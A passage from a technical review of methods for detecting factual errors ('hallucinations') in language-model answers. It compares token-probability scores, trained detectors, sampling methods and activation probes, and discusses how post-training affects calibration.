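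Compared with the plain probability of the answer, the method raised the mean AUROC over six open models from 0.753 to 0.794 on Natural Questions and from 0.873 to 0.889 on TriviaQA. It added 98% less time than CCP on average. But Cao and colleagues tested it only on short answers, where the question determines what kind of claim comes next. In a biography, "Vienna" as a possible alternative to "1892" would still lower the score of "1892", because a city and a year belong in different groups. A fixed grouping can also put a word with two meanings in the wrong group for a particular sentence.

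### The Mu-SHROOM and MUCH benchmarks

To compare these methods fairly, researchers need answers with each wrong part marked. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a competition in which 43 teams tried to find the wrong passages in chatbot answers in 14 languages. The people who marked the passages often disagreed about where an error began and ended.

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark built from Mu-SHROOM's questions in English, French, German and Spanish, about 200 per language. Four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered each question at two temperatures. The benchmark includes the logits of the 24 most probable candidate tokens at every position, so other researchers can test new scores without running the models again.

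Dentan and colleagues split answers into claims with a simple program that starts a new claim at punctuation marks and common function words. In "The first Carolingian king was Clovis", the error falls in a separate claim, "was Clovis". The program takes 0.2% of the time the chatbot needs to write the answer. They estimate that splitting the answer with a language model takes at least as long as writing it.

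GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labeled each claim using excerpts from a relevant Wikipedia page. The researchers kept only the answers where the two models agreed on every claim, which left 4,873 answers containing 20,751 claims. Two people then checked 200 of these answers and mostly agreed with the automatic labels. The filtering made the labels more reliable, but it probably also made the test easier, because it removed about a quarter of the answers, including many ambiguous ones.

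The labeling rules also count details attached to an error as wrong, such as the birth date of the wrong person. This makes detection harder, because such details often have high probabilities.

| Score | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Added time, as a share of writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 0.639 | 124% |
| SAR's token weighting | 0.746 | 0.603 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.591 | 0.5% |
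| Token probability | 0.732 | 0.574 | 0.5% |

CCP was again the most accurate method, with an AUROC 0.035 higher than entropy's, but it more than doubled the total time. At a threshold where 80% of the claims it flagged were wrong, it flagged only 23.5% of all the wrong claims. CCP and SAR also did worse outside English, especially in Spanish, because their entailment model was trained mainly on English text.

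Fadeeva and colleagues had measured a much smaller slowdown. In their test with Mistral 7B, CCP raised the running time from 18.5 to 20.1 seconds, or about 8%, not counting the time to split the answer into claims. Both studies used the same entailment model, so the difference probably comes from the hardware, the speed of the chatbots and how the software grouped the comparisons.

### Kernel Token Contradiction

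Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC), a 2026 method from the group behind MUCH, replaces the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. At each position, it takes the 24 most probable candidate tokens and works in four steps.

The first step estimates which candidates contradict each other. The software has already counted, for every token in the vocabulary, which tokens most often stand directly before or after it on Wikipedia. It keeps the ν most frequent neighbors, where ν is usually 3 to 5. The compatibility of two candidates is

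w = 1 − (number of shared neighbors) / ν

A value of 0 means the candidate tokens contradict each other, and 1 means they don't. The method assumes that rival facts can fill the same place in a sentence. "699" and "499" get a low value because they appear beside similar tokens, while "an" and "the" usually appear beside different ones and get a higher value. If one candidate is the beginning of another, the software sets the value to 1, since the model may still write the rest of the word.

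Synonyms can often stand in the same place too, so Dentan and colleagues checked the idea on 300 pairs of words. The average compatibility was 0.86 for synonyms, 0.84 for pairs such as "dog" and "animal", and 0.57 for related but different things such as "France" and "Germany". Within this last group, pairs of months averaged 0.24, but pairs of animals averaged 0.83, almost the same as synonyms. The method should therefore be better at detecting doubt between two months than between two animals.

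The second step treats the candidates as points in a network, with w as the strength of the link between each pair. If A is the table of link strengths and D is a table with each point's total link strength on its diagonal, then

L = D − A

κ = exp(−τL)

The table κ, called the heat kernel, describes how far heat placed on one candidate would spread along the links in a time τ, usually 0.2 or 0.3. Heat spreads evenly among compatible candidates, and they become hard to tell apart. Contradictory candidates have no links between them, so the heat stays where it started.

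The third step brings in the probabilities. The software rescales the 24 probabilities to add up to 1, places them on the diagonal of a table Π, and computes

M = Π^(1/2) κ Π^(1/2), divided by the sum of its diagonal

Candidates with almost no probability now have almost no direct weight.

The last step computes the Von Neumann entropy of M, a version of entropy that physicists developed for quantum systems:

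KTC = −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M, which are non-negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. If no candidates are linked, the eigenvalues are the rescaled probabilities, and KTC equals ordinary entropy with natural logarithms. Links concentrate the total in fewer eigenvalues, which lowers the score.

With ten equally likely candidates and τ = 0.3, if all of them contradict each other, every eigenvalue is 0.1 and the score is ln 10, or 2.30. If none do, L has one eigenvalue of 0 and nine of 10. The eigenvalues of κ are then 1 and nine copies of e⁻³, or about 0.05. Dividing by their sum, 1.45, gives one eigenvalue of 0.69 and nine of 0.034, for a score of about 1.30. The contrast is much stronger with the method's usual 24 candidates, as the next table shows.

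| Candidates (τ = 0.3) | Ordinary entropy | KTC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 equally likely, all contradictory | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10 equally likely, all compatible | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| 24 equally likely, all contradictory | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| 24 equally likely, all compatible | 3.18 | 0.14 |
| 2 with half the probability each, 22 with almost none, all contradictory | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 with half the probability each, 22 with almost none, all compatible | 0.69 | 0.05 |
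| The same, except that the 2 likely ones contradict each other | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The fifth and sixth rows resemble the two cases at the start. An even split between prices scores 0.69 and an even split between articles scores 0.05, although their ordinary entropy is the same. The last row shows a weakness in the score, since two contradictory candidates can get a low score if both are compatible with the 22 unlikely ones. Heat then passes between the two through the unlikely candidates. After "$1,", most of the unlikely candidates would also be numbers, so this should seldom affect prices. It could matter where the unlikely candidates are a mix of unrelated words.

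### How much the meanings add

Dentan and colleagues compared KTC with the older methods on 698 human-annotated answers from MUCH and Mu-SHROOM. The answers came from 16 open models and contained 9,359 claims in four languages. Besides AUROC, the researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve up to a recall of 20%, which is the average precision when the most suspicious claims are flagged first, until a fifth of the errors have been found. This measure matters for services meant to show few warnings, most of them correct.

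The table gives each method's best result on each measure. CCP and SAR needed different settings for the two measures. Their times are for a GPU, while those for KTC and entropy are for an ordinary processor.

| Score | Best AUROC | Added time | Best area up to 20% recall | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTC | 0.680 | 5.6% | 0.78 | 5.6% |
| CCP | 0.691 | 135% | 0.69 | 72% |
| SAR's token weighting | 0.677 | 13% | 0.67 | 8% |
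| Token entropy | 0.673 | 3% | 0.70 | 3% |

CCP had a slightly higher AUROC, but KTC was clearly better among the most suspicious claims. Dentan and colleagues report that KTC adds 5.6% to the writing time, compared with 46% for CCP on a GPU. The 46% is for a faster setting of CCP, with an AUROC of 0.667 and an area of 0.63, so the gap in speed is even larger when CCP uses its best-scoring setting.

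The comparison may make KTC look better than it is, because the researchers chose its settings on the same answers they used to evaluate it. They tried 30 combinations and reported the best eight. They chose the other methods' best results the same way, but from only 18 combinations for CCP, nine for SAR and three for entropy.

As a check, the eight chosen versions of KTC were run on 4,673 other answers from MUCH with the same settings. KTC's best AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.775 for CCP and 0.737 for entropy. For the area up to 20% recall, KTC reached 0.935, CCP 0.937 and entropy 0.888, so KTC no longer led CCP among the most suspicious claims. That area depends on so few claims that a few wrong labels can change it considerably, and these answers had only automatic labels. They also came from the same pool of questions, so the check shows little about how KTC would perform on new subjects.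 On this evidence, KTC's main advantage over CCP is speed.

The two research groups disagree about whether a smaller entailment model could make CCP faster. Fadeeva and colleagues found that one with 22 million parameters worked as well as one with 350 million. Dentan and colleagues tried one with 70 million, and CCP's AUROC fell to about 0.57. Their small model has "binary" in its name, which suggests it only separates entailment from everything else. CCP also needs to separate contradiction from neutral, so the poor result may be due to this particular model rather than its size.

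Dentan and colleagues also measured how much each part of KTC contributes, using the area under the precision-recall curve. The area was 0.404 with the Wikipedia statistics alone, 0.452 with the probabilities alone, and 0.476 with both. Most of the signal therefore comes from the probabilities, and the meanings of the candidates add a modest improvement. The meanings can't help when the model gives nearly all of its probability to one wrong candidate, because neither method then has a rival to compare it with.

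## Trained detectors, repeated sampling and internal signals compared

Token entropy, CCP and KTC use fixed formulas, whereas a trained detector learns from examples of right and wrong answers which patterns of probabilities tend to accompany errors. It can use every position in an answer, but it may pick up patterns specific to its training questions that don't hold for others. The two main alternatives are repeated sampling, which compares several answers to the same question, and probes, small classifiers applied to the model's internal activations.

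### The entropy production rate

Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, began with the average token entropy over an answer, which they call the entropy production rate (EPR). They then trained a weighted version, WEPR, which splits the entropy at each position into one term per candidate:

s = −p log₂ p

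For the composer's four possible birth years, the terms are 0.44, 0.48, 0.39 and 0.21 bits, which add up to the entropy of 1.53 bits apart from rounding. The software sorts the candidates at each position by probability. For each rank k, it finds the average of the term over the whole answer and its highest value anywhere in the answer. It then adds these up with learned weights:

WEPR = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ · average(sₖ) + Σₖ γₖ · maximum(sₖ)

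The detector uses the maximum as well as the average because a single uncertain name barely changes the average. A final formula turns the sum into an estimated probability that the answer is right. With 15 candidates per position, the detector has only 31 weights to learn, which takes a few hundred to a few thousand marked answers. The β weights also give each token a score, which the software can show while the model is still writing.

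The method needs few candidates per token. In 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small 24B, the candidates after the tenth usually had a combined probability of less than 0.01%, and AUROC stopped improving at about eight to ten candidates. Temperature also has little effect, because OpenAI's service and the widely used vLLM software report log-probabilities calculated before the temperature adjustment. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 changed the AUROC for one model by less than 0.01.

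The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA. HalluDetect, an earlier trained detector, also uses the probabilities of a single answer, while SelfCheckGPT compares ten sampled answers.

| Model | EPR | WEPR | HalluDetect | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.787 | 0.790 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.790 | 0.701 |
| Phi-4 14.7B | 0.782 | 0.854 | 0.838 | 0.714 |
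| Ministral 8B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.811 |

Another model labelled the answers, and people agreed with it on 95.7% of 1,333 samples, so the labels are fairly reliable. However, the answers were short, and Moslonka and colleagues also report false alarms caused by uncertainty about wording, especially at the start of an answer.

### LOS-Net and HALT

*Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) presents LOS-Net, a detector that, unlike WEPR, takes the order of the tokens into account. For each position, LOS-Net receives the 1,000 highest probabilities in descending order, plus the probability and rank of the chosen token. A small transformer (the type of network used in chatbots) with about a million parameters processes the whole sequence and estimates whether the answer is correct.

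With Mistral 7B, LOS-Net reached an AUROC of 0.73 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and 0.72 on questions about film roles. The best untrained methods reached 0.63 and 0.66. The largest gain was on IMDB, from 0.62 to 0.95, but there the model only had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, so the result is weak evidence about detecting wrong names and dates. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also trained versions that used only the chosen token's probability and rank. Adding the other candidate tokens raised the AUROC for Mistral by 0.03 to 0.04 on each dataset.

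*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) treats the log-probabilities as a time series. At each position, its detector receives 20 log-probabilities and five numbers calculated from them, such as the entropy among the tokens the model did not choose and the change in uncertainty since the previous token. A recurrent network, which carries information from one position to the next, processes the series both forwards and backwards. HALT then averages the network's output over the 15% of positions with the strongest response and converts the average into one error probability for the whole answer.

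Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labeled responses and tested it on ten kinds of task, including summaries, factual questions, mathematics and code. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wrong and correct answers, where F1 combines precision and recall. HALT scored 0.670, compared with 0.430 for the best classifier that used only summary statistics of the same log-probabilities, so the order of the probabilities seems to carry useful information. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so length does not explain the result.

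Other models had written many of these responses. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to record a probability for each token in the text. A low probability meant that Llama would probably have written something else, whether or not the model that wrote the response was uncertain. HALT also needs the finished response, because it processes the tokens backwards as well as forwards. A version that processed them only forwards, as a detector must during generation, scored 0.600.

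Neither LOS-Net nor HALT is clearly better. Shapiro and colleagues trained a version of LOS-Net on their own data with 20 candidates per position, and it scored 0.613. But on HotpotQA and the film questions, LOS-Net versions trained on those datasets had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.77, while HALT, which was not trained on either, had 0.65 and 0.66.

### Adding the identities of the tokens

Both detectors discard the candidates' text, so, like plain entropy, they treat doubt between two prices the same as equal doubt between "an" and "the". *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this a blind spot and points out that training cannot recover information missing from the input.

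Goldshtein and colleagues' detector, GURI, learns from the ten most probable candidates at each position. It identifies every token in a shared vocabulary by a fixed list of 3,072 random numbers. A small network combines each candidate's list with its probability, and a transformer like LOS-Net's uses the results to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The lists are matched to the candidates' text instead of a model's own token numbering, so the same detector can be used on output from different models.

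The table gives mean AUROC for three open models (Ministral 8B, Gemma 12B and Llama 3.2 3B), with GPT-4.1 in the last two columns. The simple score is whichever of the average, minimum or maximum token probability worked best on separate validation data.

| Questions | Simple score | LOS-Net | GURI | LOS-Net, GPT-4.1 | GURI, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
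| TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Natural Questions with a supplied text | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The random tags worked better than tags that encode the tokens' meanings in all nine combinations of open model and dataset, so GURI probably doesn't compare meanings as CCP does. It may instead learn that certain candidates, or the kinds of question that produce them, often accompany errors. A version given the identities of only the alternatives did at least as well as the full detector, while one given only the identity of the written token did slightly worse.

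For the open models, the researchers made every answer run to exactly 100 tokens, even if the model would have stopped earlier, and counted an answer as right if the reference answer appeared anywhere in that text. This is a flaw because the extra text could affect both the labels and the scores. For GPT-4.1, they only set an upper limit of 50 tokens, and the average gain over LOS-Net was smaller, at 0.04 compared with 0.07 for the open models.

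### Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT

Token probabilities from a single answer show only the alternatives at each step of that answer. When asked what a little-known protein does, a model may begin with a likely phrase such as "plays a crucial role in", with its uncertainty about the function spread over many later words. Sampling ten answers makes that uncertainty obvious if each one names a different function.

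Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. In the version by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the software samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c, estimated from the token probabilities of the answers in it. If the service hides token probabilities, the share of answers in each group works about as well. Suppose that five of ten answers say the composer was born in 1871, three say 1874 and two say 1878. The semantic entropy is then 1.03. If all ten give 1871 in different words, it is 0.

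Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with models from 2023. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores shared meanings. Errors in grouping can cause false alarms, as happened when the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers about when a television service launched.

A new sample of a long answer may cover entirely different facts. The researchers therefore split GPT-4's biographies into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

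*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) handles long answers more directly by sampling 20 further responses to the same request and comparing each sentence of the original with all of them. In one version, a language model checks whether each sample supports the sentence. If 14 of the 20 do not support it, the sentence scores 0.7. Another version uses an entailment model and, like CCP, leaves out the neutral label.

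Manakul and colleagues compared token probability with SelfCheckGPT on 1,908 sentences from GPT-3 articles, mostly about people. Human annotators marked 73% of the sentences as at least partly wrong. Token probability had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.83 for detecting these errors, compared with 0.73 for random flagging. SelfCheckGPT scored considerably higher than token probability.

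Sampling does less well in later comparisons. First-token confidence did as well as agreement among ten samples on short answers, and WEPR beat SelfCheckGPT for all four models in the earlier table. Shapiro and colleagues compared HALT's AUROC with published results for both sampling methods on three datasets, including SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and XSUM (news summaries).

| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | XSUM |
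|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HALT | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The ranking depends heavily on the dataset. The sampling results also come from a different paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gaps.

The difference in computation is much clearer. Moslonka and colleagues measured at least ten seconds per answer for SelfCheckGPT, compared with about 80 millionths of a second for WEPR. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. With 20 extra responses, the chatbot needs about 21 times its normal computation, plus more to compare them.

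Sampling also misses errors that a model repeats. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the errors by pattern. For some questions the model gave more than ten different answers, and sampling detects these errors easily. For others it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The more often a model repeats a wrong answer, the lower the semantic entropy, which makes the error harder to detect.

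### Probes on the model's activations

At every token, each layer of the network produces numbers called activations, from which the model computes its logits. Researchers can train a probe to predict from these activations whether an answer is right. The probe needs access to the model's internals, but the model doesn't have to generate extra answers.

Orgad and colleagues found that most of the information about correctness is in the exact answer tokens, the ones that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, a probe on the last token of the response had an AUROC of 0.71, while one on the answer itself had 0.85. Using the answer tokens also raised the AUROC of the minimum logit, an untrained score, from 0.63 to 0.75.

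The probe worked best at the last answer token, whereas entropy in short answers is most informative at the first. This may be because the activations at the last token reflect the whole name, while the choice between competing names happens at the start.

Activations also seem to contain information that the probabilities lack. When Orgad and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of 30 sampled answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some questions where the model had no preference for the right answer. In Sok and colleagues' experiment with 36 starting characters, choosing by total log-probability gained only about 2 points.

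*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that detect invented names, dates and citations while the model writes a long answer. To make training data, the researchers asked models for detailed answers about science, law, famous people and other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities (names, dates and similar details), searched the web for each one, and labeled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two labels as errors.

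These labels contain many mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test with errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labeling process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The simplest probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one token, taken from a layer near the end of the network, and w and b are learned. The function σ turns the result into a probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds almost no work and can give its score as soon as the token appears. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Training at first rewards a correct score on every token, then gradually shifts to the highest score in each entity, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

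A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's layers. The adapters can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from the model's original probabilities.

The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact consists of requests for detailed answers, HealthBench of medical questions, and MATH of mathematics problems. For entities, the first row is equivalent to the minimum token probability.

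| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

On long answers, semantic entropy was no better than token probability despite requiring more computation, and both probes did much better. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the LoRA probe detected 72% of the invented entities in LongFact answers, compared with 30% for token probability. The probes' advantage was smaller on short answers. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, token entropy scored higher than the simple probe (0.94 vs. 0.92).

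The comparison favors the probes because they were trained on Claude's labels, while the rival scores used no training. Similar labels decided which entities counted as errors in the long-answer tests, so the probes could benefit from learning Claude's mistakes. A detector like LOS-Net, trained on the same labels, would show how much of the gain comes from the activations, but Obeso and colleagues did not test one.

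Entity probes also have trouble with false connections between real things. If a chatbot says the composer studied in Vienna when she actually studied in Prague, no name in the sentence is invented. In such cases the labels sometimes covered a whole phrase, so the probes catch some of these errors.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer and substitute "I don't know" whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this raised the accuracy of the remaining answers. But reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical.

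### Results on new topics and new models

A trained detector is most useful if it works on questions and models outside its training data. The table shows how well detection worked when researchers changed the questions or the model without retraining the detector.

| Detector | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WEPR | From TriviaQA to WebQuestions, another set of short questions | AUROC fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.65–0.73 |
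| HALT | From Llama's probabilities to Qwen's | Macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54 |
| LOS-Net | New model or new questions | No better than simple probability scores |
| GURI | New model, same questions | Beat the simple score in 17 of 18 cases |
| GURI | Between questions with and without a supplied text | AUROC of 0.53 |
| Simple entity probe | Medical questions | AUROC of 0.87, the same as on LongFact |
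| Entity probe with LoRA | Answers written by another model | AUROC usually 0.02–0.04 lower |

Harder questions or labels probably explain part of WEPR's drop on WebQuestions, since plain EPR, which needs no training, also fell there. WEPR's average lead over EPR shrank from 0.07 to 0.04. WEPR also transferred to questions about a company's annual report, where it detected whether the model had received the relevant page with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94. That test used only 50 questions and did not measure whether the answers were wrong.

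Retraining a detector is often quick, though collecting the marked answers is likely to be harder. HALT needs a new detector for each model, which takes minutes to train on one graphics processor. After less than a minute of extra training on the new data, LOS-Net beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 transfers to a new model and 15 of 18 transfers to a new dataset.

Probes do not always transfer well to new datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely beat the minimum logit of the answer tokens, except between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on activations got worse on datasets it wasn't trained on, while semantic entropy needs no training.

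The wide range of subjects and the long answers in Obeso and colleagues' training data may both explain their better results. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. A follow-up, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), replaced the simple probe with a small neural network and reported better detection of invented entities.

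Some high scores in this field come from flaws in the datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put both a correct and a wrong answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval's questions, with sampling methods close to guessing. This is little evidence that probes detect errors in ordinary answers. The same paper's probe scores of 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, are more informative because the wording comparison reached only 0.69 there.

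Hussain and Kantarcioglu got very different results on the two datasets without this flaw. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, two probes trained on labeled answers reached about 0.91, while methods that learned without labels scored close to chance. On RAGTruth, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

Other researchers did better on RAGTruth. HALT had an AUROC of 0.71, and *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports 0.88 to 0.89 for probes on a separate model that reads the finished answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 responses, 400 of them for training, and averaged the activations over each response. Both choices could make a short unsupported phrase harder to detect, so their result probably doesn't show that detection on RAGTruth is impossible.

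## Calibration, and errors made with high probability

A warning based on token probabilities works only if wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities than right ones. Pretraining encourages this because it penalizes misplaced confidence. Post-training weakens this relationship, and after written reasoning, the final answer's probability can fail to reflect most of the model's uncertainty. Some errors have a high probability even in a pretrained model that answers without written reasoning.

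### Why pretraining leads to calibration

For every token in the training text, the model incurs a penalty, called the loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Suppose that on one group of questions a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 and a single rival 0.3, but the preferred answer is right only 60% of the time. The average loss is

0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

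If the model gave its preferred answer 0.6 instead, the average loss would be

0.6 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673

No other probability gives a lower loss. Overconfidence and underconfidence both cost something, so training pushes the probability towards the actual frequency.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this argument from single tokens to whole answers. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of the form "wherever the confidence is 0.7, lower it to 0.6" would reduce its loss. The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that pretraining has already made every correction that is easy for the network to learn. A correction should be easy to learn if the network can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each possible answer. The network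 can plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?", but this is much less plausible for a long calculation.

To test the theory, they asked the model each question 50 times at temperature 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. This share differs from a token probability, but the two would be nearly equal if every answer were a single token with only one spelling.

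Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference to calibration, because smaller models got more questions wrong but were correspondingly less confident.

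### What post-training changes

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, found that pretrained models were well calibrated when questions were put in a suitable form. According to Yeom and colleagues, who summarize both this result and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning from human feedback made its calibration substantially worse.

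The invented composer from earlier shows why this can happen. Suppose the model's probabilities for her birth year (0.60, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.05) are also the true chances that each year is right. If the chatbot samples its answers from these probabilities, it will be right about 43% of the time. If it always answers 1871, it will be right 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers therefore favors moving all the probability to 1871. The chatbot then gets more questions right, but it gives 1871 a token probability near 1 even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

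Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which kind of post-training worsens calibration. The pretrained model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further on example responses with the same loss as in pretraining. A third version, which had also been trained on pairs of better and worse responses, was significantly miscalibrated. Many of their other post-trained models were also miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

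Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems to have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models became more confident during this training, and more overconfident on mathematics. Their expected calibration error was already above 0.3 before the training.

Developers can train models to be less overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a reward for calibration when training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and measured the confidence the model stated in words, not its token probabilities. On a version of HotpotQA, the expected calibration error was 0.09, compared with 0.38 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was almost the same. But the AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58, so the stated confidence was still little better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 61%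 of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 61% confidence in every answer, but its confidence would not help anyone find the errors.

Poorly calibrated scores can still detect errors. If post-training only raised all the scores without changing their order, a developer could move the threshold. Obeso and colleagues' results on short answers show that token probabilities remain useful in post-trained chatbots. Detection suffers more when nearly all the scores end up close to 1, because the scores for right and wrong answers then differ only slightly.

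### Wrong answers given with certainty

A model sometimes assigns high probability to a wrong answer even though it can give the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) looked for such errors on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, using pretrained and post-trained versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models.

The researchers first established which answers a model knew. They put each question to the model six times, each time after three example questions with answers. They used greedy decoding once and sampling at temperature 0.5 five times. The model counted as knowing the answer if it was right every time. The researchers then put the same question in a different setting. In one, the user was a child asking for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob was answering a test that he only needed to pass, and the text contained a few spelling mistakes.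 If the model now gave a wrong answer under greedy decoding, they counted it as an error made despite knowing the answer.

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold T that minimized

(wrong answers with certainty above T) + (right answers with certainty below T)

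This step used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the natural proportions, most answers would have been right, which would have lowered the threshold and caused more errors to count as certain.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were made with confidence above the threshold. For the pretrained Mistral model in the child setting, about 20% of the errors exceeded the threshold, a first-token probability of 0.5. In the post-trained version, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters made errors with at least as much confidence as the version with 9 billion.

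A threshold of 0.5 is low for calling an answer certain, and some errors will exceed any threshold unless the measure separates right and wrong answers perfectly. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the high-certainty errors were just noise by comparing the questions that produced them in the child setting with those that did so in the Bob setting. For the post-trained Mistral model on TriviaQA, the overlap was 36% of all the questions in either group, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. The same questions therefore tend to produce high-certainty errors in different settings, and a detector that misses such an error once will probably miss it again.

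*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), also found errors with ordinary prompts, which might seem less contrived than the child and Bob settings. Some of these prompts asked the model to be accurate and avoid speculation. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had consistently answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. Across models and settings, models gave wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times.

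Of these errors, 9% to 43% had high certainty. The table gives the average shares for Mistral 7B with ordinary prompts.

| Measure of certainty | Pretrained, TriviaQA | Pretrained, Natural Questions | Post-trained, TriviaQA | Post-trained, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
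| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

Semantic entropy also missed many of these errors, although it compares several answers. The shares do not rise consistently after post-training, because the researchers chose a new threshold for each model.

These are shares of a small group of errors. The pretrained Mistral model answered 15,493 TriviaQA questions correctly all six times and 7,650 incorrectly all six times. With ordinary prompts, it got about 5% of the first group wrong (roughly 770 questions), and about 135 of those errors had a high first-token probability. Assuming it still got the second group wrong, these high-probability errors on known facts were less than 2% of all its errors. The figure for Natural Questions is about the same.

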